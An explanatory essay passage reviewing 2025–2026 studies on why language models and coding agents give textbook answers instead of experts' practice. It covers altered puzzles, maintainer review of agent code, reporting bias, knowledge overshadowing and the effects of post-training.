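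In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a milder form of sorting, in which models read the titles and abstracts of two arXiv papers from the same field and period and predicted which had more citations. On physics papers, GPT-5.4 was right 77.4% of the time, and a smaller model trained on earlier citation records was right 81.2% of the time. Titles and abstracts therefore contain a good deal of information about what physicists will notice, but these results don't show whether that information would help a model spot a well-written fringe paper.

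### The altered Monty Hall puzzle

Collins and Thorne ran their own main test on a puzzle. In the standard Monty Hall problem, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks a box. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. The first choice has a 1/3 chance of being right, so the remaining box has a 2/3 chance of holding the car, and switching is better.

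In 2023, Colin Fraser described a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later models got this right. Collins and Thorne suggest that these models had picked up online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

To test this, they needed a version that nobody had discussed. In April 2025, they asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch if the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching, and none considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. The researchers also explained the original problem to a group of people and asked them the new question. Fourteen replied, and the researchers discarded four replies. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat, and several pointed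 out that it could provide milk or meat.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison was biased towards the humans. Two of the human replies the researchers discarded gave no explanation, and may have come from people who hadn't thought about the goat either. The researchers discarded no models for failing to explain their answers. The puzzle also doesn't specify what the contestant wants, so a model could reasonably assume the usual prize. Nobody asked the models afterwards which prize a survivor would prefer, so we can't tell whether they lacked this common sense or just didn't apply it.

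GPT-4o made another, less excusable mistake when Nikhil Anand asked it about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat was dead before it went into the box. The model put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50%, repeating the familiar written answer even though the cat was already dead.

One of Collins's own variations suggests the opposite. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. Its training data is unlikely to have included an answer to that version. It may have adapted what people had written about glass doors, but adapting an old answer to a new case is much of what we call reasoning.

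Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, because their paper published the answer. Models would also solve it if their reasoning improved, so someone would have to invent a new puzzle for each generation of models to tell the two explanations apart.

### Mathematics and the written record

Collins and Thorne go further and argue that models seem to get cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer" and writing down more of what they know. They say models fail when a question is new and nobody has written about it. Elsewhere they are more cautious and accept that better designs and training also improve models.

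Mathematical results from late 2026 refute the stronger claim. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

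The models learned a great deal of mathematics from human writing. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But nobody had written these proofs down, so the models can't have been repeating them.

Collins and Thorne see a role for computers in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress means solving set puzzles. They could put mathematics in this category, since a proof either follows the rules or doesn't. However, they also say that hypernormal science needs only time and resources, not creativity, which is hard to believe of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

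We learn much less from these successes about judging what deserves attention. Lean can check whether each step of a proof follows from the one before, but no program can check whether a paper is worth a week of a physicist's time. A model looking for a proof does have to decide which ideas are promising, and a completed proof shows that some of its choices were good. Physicists rarely get such clear feedback about the papers they ignore. People, not models, had also decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

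Extra reasoning has helped less where no such check exists. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced recent papers to their research question and theory and asked models which of four journal tiers had published each one. In management research, 11 leading models averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing and 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members. Across eight fields, GPT-5.5 was no more accurate with extended reasoning than without it.

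Gong and colleagues trained a small model on 4,479 examples of management research and the journal tier each had reached, and it scored 59.2%. They describe this kind of judgement as collective tacit knowledge, which Collins thinks people can acquire only by belonging to a community. If they are right, the published record contains more of this knowledge than Collins and Thorne think, but models need further training to use it. However, a journal's rank is only a rough measure of quality, and the small model may have learned little more than which topics the top journals tend to publish.

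Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, studied how models choose their own research projects. They gave six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers researchers published in 2026. The proposals' ideas averaged only 18% for similarity to those papers, on a scale where 100% is how well the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as the researchers but seldom proposed the same ways of tackling them.

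Experts reviewed a sample without knowing which proposals came from humans. They rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers, and gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled, so originality didn't seem to be a sign of quality here. Several of the models were small and inexpensive, so the strongest models might do better.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The laser builders had to make something work as well as judge ideas. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance.

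Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI making people about a quarter as likely to finish, or 2.6 times as likely.

Even a much larger trial with the same result would not show that the models lacked practical knowledge. The novices would fail if the models' advice left out the small things that experienced scientists do without thinking, but they would also fail if the advice was complete and they didn't know what to ask, couldn't recognise a wrong answer, or lacked the manual skill to follow a right one. Hong and colleagues discuss both the limits of the models and the difficulty novices had in using them, and leave open how much each contributed.

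A third group that could send written questions to an experienced scientist would have helped to separate these explanations. If that group had done well, poor advice from the models would be the more likely explanation. If it had done just as badly, the main obstacle would probably have been the novices' inexperience or the limits of written advice, even from an expert.

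## Writing code that a project's maintainers accept

In software, a model can do the job itself, so researchers can examine its work directly, whereas novices in the biology trial had to carry out the models' advice. Programmers run the model as an agent, a system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. They can then run the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. Agents often write code that passes these tests but that the people in charge of the project would still reject.

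### What the tests leave out

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request. A maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it into the project. Maintainers have to look after the code for years, so they care about more than whether it works today.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a code change that worked but failed a maintainer's standards. The example comes from a benchmark that Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built with the maintainers of 36 projects. The task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to standard error. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first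 line would go there.

A change can also fail the benchmark for editing files unnecessarily. The benchmark requires any new test to fail on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after a repair does not check the repair.

A model can miss an old design choice in a project's code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tiktoken, a program that splits text into tokens. When malformed characters make the splitting fail, the existing code repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks but left out this repair, and its code still passed all 18 checks for the task. A comment in the old code explained the repair, but the task description did not say that the new code needed it too.

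Agents also miss standards that are written down. The contribution guide for Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, requires an entry in the project's list of changes, but Qwen 3.5 Flash left out the entry in a change that passed 171 checks. By contrast, *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes changes that match a project's style and pass its tests but break a rule that only experts in the subject know, because nobody has written it down in the project.

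### A trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial knew such standards well, having worked on their projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

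Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for their trial's result and judged unwritten knowledge of the project to be a likely contributor. One developer described a line of code that had to be kept for an odd case involving older versions, and said a model would lack this information. The evidence for this explanation is mostly what developers said, and the trial was not designed to separate it from the others, such as project size or unreliable tools.

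The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) reported a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason.

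In a survey that May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR had some doubts about the size of the reported benefits. Its own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, reported the smallest increase in the value of their work.

### What reviewers rejected

To help explain the slowdown, METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

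Four of the 15 passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses in the code. One also had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four acceptable, but they had not written the original code and called their estimates very rough.

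One of the four was a function for cutting up text without splitting emoji. It worked, but the agent ignored an existing function that would have helped and added input checks the project didn't need. Checking inputs is common textbook advice, so the agent may have been following a general rule where people who knew the project would not. Most of the other failures do not fit that description, because textbooks, like maintainers, recommend the tests and documentation that the agent left out.

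In a later, larger comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects, and the models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

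METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections may reflect differences of opinion. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with only 47 changes, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

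The models also appeared able to handle much longer tasks when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers. Based on test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, but based on the maintainers' judgments, that length fell to about 8 minutes.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not properly solve the problem. The last two are mistakes by anyone's standard, so better tests would close part of the gap. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced fewer changes that failed the tests and more whose only problem was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially worse in this respect than the Anthropic models.

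METR asked the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests, which favored the models. But the models were also at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, whereas a human contributor normally can. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standards, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

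METR's figures give weak evidence that the gap grew between mid-2024 and late 2025. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted code. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a very wide margin of error.

No one seems to have repeated this comparison with the models of late 2026, which often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The closest evidence comes from Cognition's benchmark. Its maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to turn their judgement into a rubric. A change that fails any of the rubric's blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining standards it meets.

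In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on a slightly revised version. These scores probably cover the hardest 100 tasks, the set that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports. If so, the best score rose by about 20 points in under five months. On a new version with larger tasks and stricter standards, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

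Models are therefore getting better at meeting maintainers' standards. But these scores don't show whether the gap between passing tests and meeting those standards has narrowed, because Cognition doesn't report how often the same changes would pass ordinary tests alone. Cognition also uses models to grade code quality and has a commercial interest in the subject.

Real projects accept far more of the agents' work than METR's maintainers did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merge 84.3% of pull requests from Claude and 73.5% of those from OpenAI's Codex. The difference may be partly because people improve the agents' work first. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests by hand and concluded that merge decisions are a poor measure of an agent's ability, because people often help with successful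 changes and projects reject others for reasons unrelated to the code.

Reviewers may also have become less strict. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, even in projects where agents were not active. Companies may differ from open-source projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used data from 718 firms, found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted agents.

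Agents' code also causes somewhat more trouble after merging. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests from agents with 5,044 from people working on the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

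Some of the standards that maintainers enforce may matter little when agents do the later work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measured how well agents could build on code that earlier agents had changed. Most of the harm came from changes that had made existing tests fail. Code that passed those tests caused no detectable harm, and none of the code features the researchers examined predicted trouble. The study did not measure the effect on people, who might find the same code harder to read and change.

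### Whether public records help

Programmers record far more of their work than teachers or doctors do. Open-source projects publish every revision, along with many of the reviews and arguments that led to it. Model developers can also use tests to reward working code in post-training. If models depart from practice mainly because it hasn't been recorded, they should depart from it least in software.

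We can't say how the size of this problem in software compares with its size in medicine, because there is no common scale for comparing a rejected pull request with a poor choice of cancer treatment. But the problem in software is not small, and it appears even where the records are unusually complete. The two projects in METR's 2025 comparison conducted all their communication in public, and METR's staff judged that an agent could complete each task without private information. The agent could search the project and the internet, but it produced nothing the staff considered ready to merge.

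He and colleagues tested more directly whether agents use what a project has recorded. They identified 160 standards in six projects, then checked how many of the relevant ones three small models met on 121 tasks. They separated standards for how the program behaves from standards for contributions, such as tests, documentation and style. They also repeated the tasks with the models given a guide to each project's standards, which another model had compiled from the project's files.

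| Model | Contribution standards met | With guide | Behaviour standards met | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 49% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% | 43% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% | 33% | 88% | 90% |

The guide contained only what the models could in principle have worked out from the files, so the improvement shows that they had been failing to find or apply information available to them. Even with the guide, they missed at least half of the contribution standards. Larger models may do better, but a lack of written information can't be the main reason these three fell short.

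The models did best on the code's behaviour, which automatic tests can check. This fits another explanation, that developers have trained models to pass such tests and paid less attention to everything else. METR raises this possibility, but neither study compared models with different training.

Missing records probably still explain some of the failures, because even public projects often don't record the reasons for their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers usually gave no reason when they flagged or closed low-quality AI submissions, and that some of the reasons they did give were as vague as "looks AI to me". OpenAI points out that people wrote project records to work with each other, often over long exchanges, so the description of a problem, the merged code and the tests don't always match. A model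 trained on these records can learn what a project accepted without learning why.

Much of this missing knowledge is relational, in Collins's sense, because maintainers can state it when someone gives them a reason to. Cognition's maintainers wrote down enough of it to grade other people's code, but they did so for a private benchmark. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, to keep models from learning the answers.

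## Why models trained on text favour the written account

The maintainers who built Cognition's benchmark wrote down many of their standards. Few skilled people do this, so much of what they know is never recorded for a model to train on. Some of what is recorded is outweighed by more common versions in pretraining, or by more familiar-sounding ones in post-training. Any of these losses could lead a model to give the textbook answer, and the six cases don't all point to the same cause.

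### What experts leave out

Experts omit a great deal even when they are trying to teach. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps, drawn up partly from interviews with three other surgeons.

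| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Things to know | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In interviews about the same operation, surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted. Cognitive task analysis, the structured interviewing that Wang and colleagues used with maths teachers, raised this to only 66%.

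Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, interviewed ten trauma surgeons about inserting an emergency shunt, a tube that keeps blood flowing, into the main artery of the thigh. Those who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Only one surgeon was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The resulting description was about 70% more complete and accurate, but that surgeon may just have been better at explaining.

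Both studies are small, and neither checked whether the omitted steps affect how patients fare. The list of 46 steps also can't include anything that no surgeon managed to put into words, so the true number of omissions may be higher. But a textbook author has time to revise and colleagues to point out gaps, so a written account may be more complete than a lesson. The many decisions the surgeons left out matter most for language models, because a model can give advice without information about a surgeon's hand movements, but not without information about what to do and when.

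### What people bother to mention

People also leave out things they could easily say. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". This mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them, which they call reporting bias, is especially large for crashes.

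| Vehicle | Crashes in the US in 2006 | Mentions of such crashes | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column divides the mentions by the crashes. It is only a rough guide, because the mentions include crashes from other years and countries, but correcting for this would not bring the three figures close together.

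Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more, so they leave out whatever listeners already know or can work out. The second is that people write about what interests them, and a plane crash interests more people than a safe landing. Both reasons probably apply to skilled work. A judgement that every practitioner makes many times a day is obvious to colleagues and dull to everyone else, so practitioners have little reason to mention it.

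A language model need not copy these distortions directly. Gordon and Van Durme wrote about programs that collected separate statements. One such program had collected nearly a million statements that people can have eyes, but under 1,600 that they can have a spleen. They point out that sentences also carry information indirectly. A reader can infer from "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a maintainer who complains that a change ignores an existing function reveals a standard that the project may never have stated as a rule.

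More knowledge is lost between writing and training, though comparable figures don't seem to exist. The copier technician's private tips, the ideas that physicists drop in conversation and the transcripts of real lessons rarely reach the internet. Even a record kept deliberately can omit what mattered to a decision. The Korean cancer registry, for example, largely left out patients' wishes.

### When a common version crowds out a rare one

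Even if the expert's version is in the training data, a model may give a more common version instead. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The model associated "North Korea" with Kim so strongly that the word "singer" had little effect on the answer.

To study this, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements, so that false statements in the training data could not be the cause. The statements came in pairs with most of their words in common but different answers. "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day" is a pair of this kind. The researchers made one member of each pair between 2 and 100 times as common as the other, then measured

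R = (rate of giving the common answer to the rare prompt) / (rate of giving it to the common prompt)

Suppose a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time, and wrongly completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time. R is then 0.5. The researchers found that

R = α log(P / P₀)

where P is how many times as common the common version is, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. On this formula, going from 2 times as common to 10 times adds as much to R as going from 10 times to 50. R also rose when the distinguishing detail made up a smaller part of the prompt, and when the model was larger.

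GPT-4o's mistake about Schrödinger's cat looks like this kind of error. A short detail, that the cat was already dead, changed the correct answer, but the model's training data probably contained the usual version of the story thousands of times.

The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than today's leading models probably have. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because neither rate can exceed 100%. The results therefore don't show that the largest models are the worst at rare facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues could often recover the rare answer without more training, by giving more weight to the part of the prompt that the model had neglected. This finding is more useful for judging whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it.

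### What post-training rewards

Post-training can narrow a model's answers further, because the people who rate them like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. From a public collection of rated answers, they selected 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same question had equal ratings for correctness. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that two base models (models that have had only pretraining) assigned to its wording. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

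This bias matters most when several answers seem equally good, because raters then choose the most familiar one. A rater who can't tell an expert's answer from a textbook one will find answers equally good more often than an expert would.

Much of the variety in the training text survives inside the model. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeatedly asked for the name of a US state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. When they instead asked for a list of states with probabilities, the average of Claude 4 Sonnet's lists closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that models can describe the right spread of answers but don't reproduce it when answering. On questions where every option should have been equally likely,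 more than 94% of the answers were the same option. The paper traces the problem to post-training.

Post-training does not always narrow answers, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can make a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the examples. The typical answer may also come from practitioners rather than textbooks if most people who write about the subject online are practitioners.

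### Predicting what people will do

Simple choices are a good place to look for a bias towards the recommended answer, because psychologists and economists have compared what people do with what theory recommends in thousands of them. In a choice between gambles, the standard recommendation is to pick the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10, for example, has an expected value of $5.

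Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's answers to 9,831 such choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational predictions, which were closer to what the humans had done.

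Liu and colleagues suggest two causes. Editors remove mistakes from books and articles before models train on them, and raters may reward the behaviour they expect from people, which is more rational than how people actually behave. In a second task, GPT-4o judged how strongly each of 47 choices revealed a liking for a particular sweet, and its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People make such judgements as if others chose rationally, so GPT-4o may have learned quite accurately what people believe about one another. A model trained on what Argyris's management consultant said about handling disagreements would likewise have learned his espoused theory.

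But training text may not be the only cause. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with expected value. With it, the model may have moved towards the rational answer because expected value was the obvious thing to calculate.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested the effect of post-training by comparing 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. Both models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, such as haggling over a price or dividing a sum of money. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models received identical prompts, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the post-trained model, so prompt format doesn't explain the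 result. Asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't change the result either.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training steers models towards behaviour that people approve of, such as fairness, while real players bluff and retaliate. The result reversed in simpler settings, where post-trained models won about four times as often as they lost on single-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history with each other. In the single-round games, where people often do roughly what game theory recommends, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the theory.

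This is the best evidence that post-training can hide what a model learned about people's behaviour in pretraining, but it has limitations. About half of the possible comparisons dropped out, either because neither model predicted people well or because a model gave too little probability to the permitted answers. The people in the study played against language models, and they might play differently against other people.

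Other studies have mixed results, partly because they test what models choose for themselves rather than what they expect people to choose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more than the safe option and 3% of the time when it was worth less. For the older GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning pushes models towards the most valuable option. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models became more human-like on tasks about preferences, and were often rational only on tasks about beliefs.

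Models can also make human-like choices through a different process from people's. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a premium one. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade made every model choose the premium product more often, as it does with people. According to the theory they were testing, this happens because people care less about price and more about quality when they read such descriptions. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes.

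None of these studies involved experts, and choosing the higher expected value is often the better decision. The studies show that a model can mispredict people's choices by predicting what people recommend instead.

### Four explanations and the six cases

There are at least four ways to explain why a model gives the textbook answer, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
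|---|---|
| The training data doesn't contain the practice | No rewording of the question brings out the expert's answer, and models do best in fields that record the most |
| The data contains it, but a more common version outweighs it | A hint brings out the expert's answer, and the errors match the common version |
| The question omits context that practitioners rely on | Experts who receive only the same information answer as the model does |
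| Post-training rewards answers that are easy to defend | The same model was closer to practice before post-training |

The ratings of maths lessons fit the missing-data explanation best. Few such lessons are online, and extra reasoning didn't help, though Hardy and Kim didn't test the explanation directly.

Models may favour the written account because text often leaves out practitioners' reasons. In software, for example, maintainers often reject a change without explaining why. A lack of information about the standards themselves is a less likely explanation, because coding agents miss many standards that they could work out from a project's own files.

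Nobody seems to have tested whether models can tell fringe physics papers from mainstream ones, so we don't yet know whether there is a gap to explain in physics.

**Outweighed data.** Tutoring provides the clearest sign that a model can have useful knowledge and not use it, since GPT-4o's replies improved when it followed its own description of good teaching, but that doesn't show that a more common version had outweighed this knowledge. The breast cancer questions are closer to showing this, because at least one model used a major trial on some questions and left it out on others. The altered puzzles fit this explanation best, because the wrong answers were right for the famous versions.

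Overshadowing doesn't explain the script concordance test results, because it should make a model neglect a small, unusual detail, whereas the models treated irrelevant details as important. Reporting bias is a better explanation, since writers of all kinds, not just of textbooks and exam questions, seldom mention a fact unless it matters. Doctors have read the same kind of text, but they have also seen many patients with details that turned out to mean nothing. No one has tested this explanation, and the way the test is scored may account for some of the gap.

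Liver cancer is the strongest case for missing context as an explanation. The doctors could examine and talk to their patients, while the models had only a registry entry and the guidelines. With so little information, a general answer was reasonable. The Korean researchers did not ask liver specialists to choose treatments from the registry entries alone, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from missing context.

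Missing context explains much less in tutoring and diagnosis. The doctors who took the script concordance test read the same short cases as the models, and the teachers who wrote expert replies worked from the same excerpts as GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found in interviews that teachers inferred how well the child understood the topic and used this to choose a reply. Filling in missing context this way is part of the skill. In software, METR's staff judged that the tasks in their 2025 comparison needed no private information.

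**Post-training.** None of the six cases compares the same model before and after post-training, which is the test most needed for this explanation. Some indirect evidence comes from tutoring replies, where GPT-4 gave away the answer far more often than Anthropic's Sonnet did. Their developers probably pretrained them on similar internet text, so the difference may well come from post-training.

Post-training may also explain why coding agents do best on the standards that tests can check, though rewarding models for passing tests is different from rewarding them for giving answers that are easy to defend.

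The medical evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recommended more tests before treating liver cancer, which is easy to defend. But Claude Opus 4.7 understated emergencies, which is hard to defend, and did so much more often in conversation than when it had to choose from a list.

**Ordinary mistakes.** Some failures don't need any of the four explanations. The models that recommended an immunotherapy after breast surgery because it works before surgery made a bad inference that they wouldn't have found in a textbook. Much of the code that maintainers rejected broke something else or didn't solve the problem. In both cases, someone had read the models' work and sorted the errors by type. Where researchers recorded only a score, as with the lesson ratings, it is much harder to tell whether a model followed the written account or reasoned badly. The models agreed with one another on the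 lessons, which suggests a shared bias more than careless reasoning, but that bias could come from the written account of good teaching, similar post-training or something misleading in the transcripts.

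## Whether recorded practice and expert grading change the result

If models favour the written account because experts' work is missing from their training data, adding records of that work should help. The investment firm Bridgewater Associates tried this on a task its staff do constantly, picking out the news and financial documents that matter to an investment decision. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) reports that versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini got this right only about half the time, and that better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater then trained a smaller, cheaper model with its experts' help and data, and it was right about 85% of the time.

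Bridgewater's team concluded that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words. The result fits that view, but an answer presumably counted as "right" if it agreed with the firm's own experts, so the result doesn't show that the model's choices would make more money.

### What developers collect from professionals

The simplest record is a worked task, made up of a request, the files that came with it and the finished product. OpenAI collected 1,320 of these from professionals in 44 occupations for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers $15 to $200 for each sample of their past work. A finished product rarely shows which versions the professional rejected, or why. Both collections exist to test models, but a set made for training would have the same gap.

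Simulated workplaces can capture the steps too. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes several on its page for the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. In one, an agent carries out a business task with working software, and the test checks the final state of the simulated company's databases. Another test counts how many objectives an agent achieves without breaking the rules. Neither score depends on whether a professional would have done the job the way the agent did.

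Developers disclose little about their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement mentions "targeted training for professional environments" but doesn't describe the data. Developers seem to have published even less about recordings of people at work, which could preserve hesitations and false starts that are missing from the finished work.

Professionals also have reasons not to share what they know. According to The Straits Times, they may fear being replaced by the system they help to train, and may find it safer to keep charging by the hour for their knowledge. They may also fear losing control of their work. In the early 20th century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors to time and record every job. Managers then told workers exactly how to do each job and how long to take, and strikes broke out. But workers who cooperate might get more useful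 tools, more interesting jobs and higher pay.

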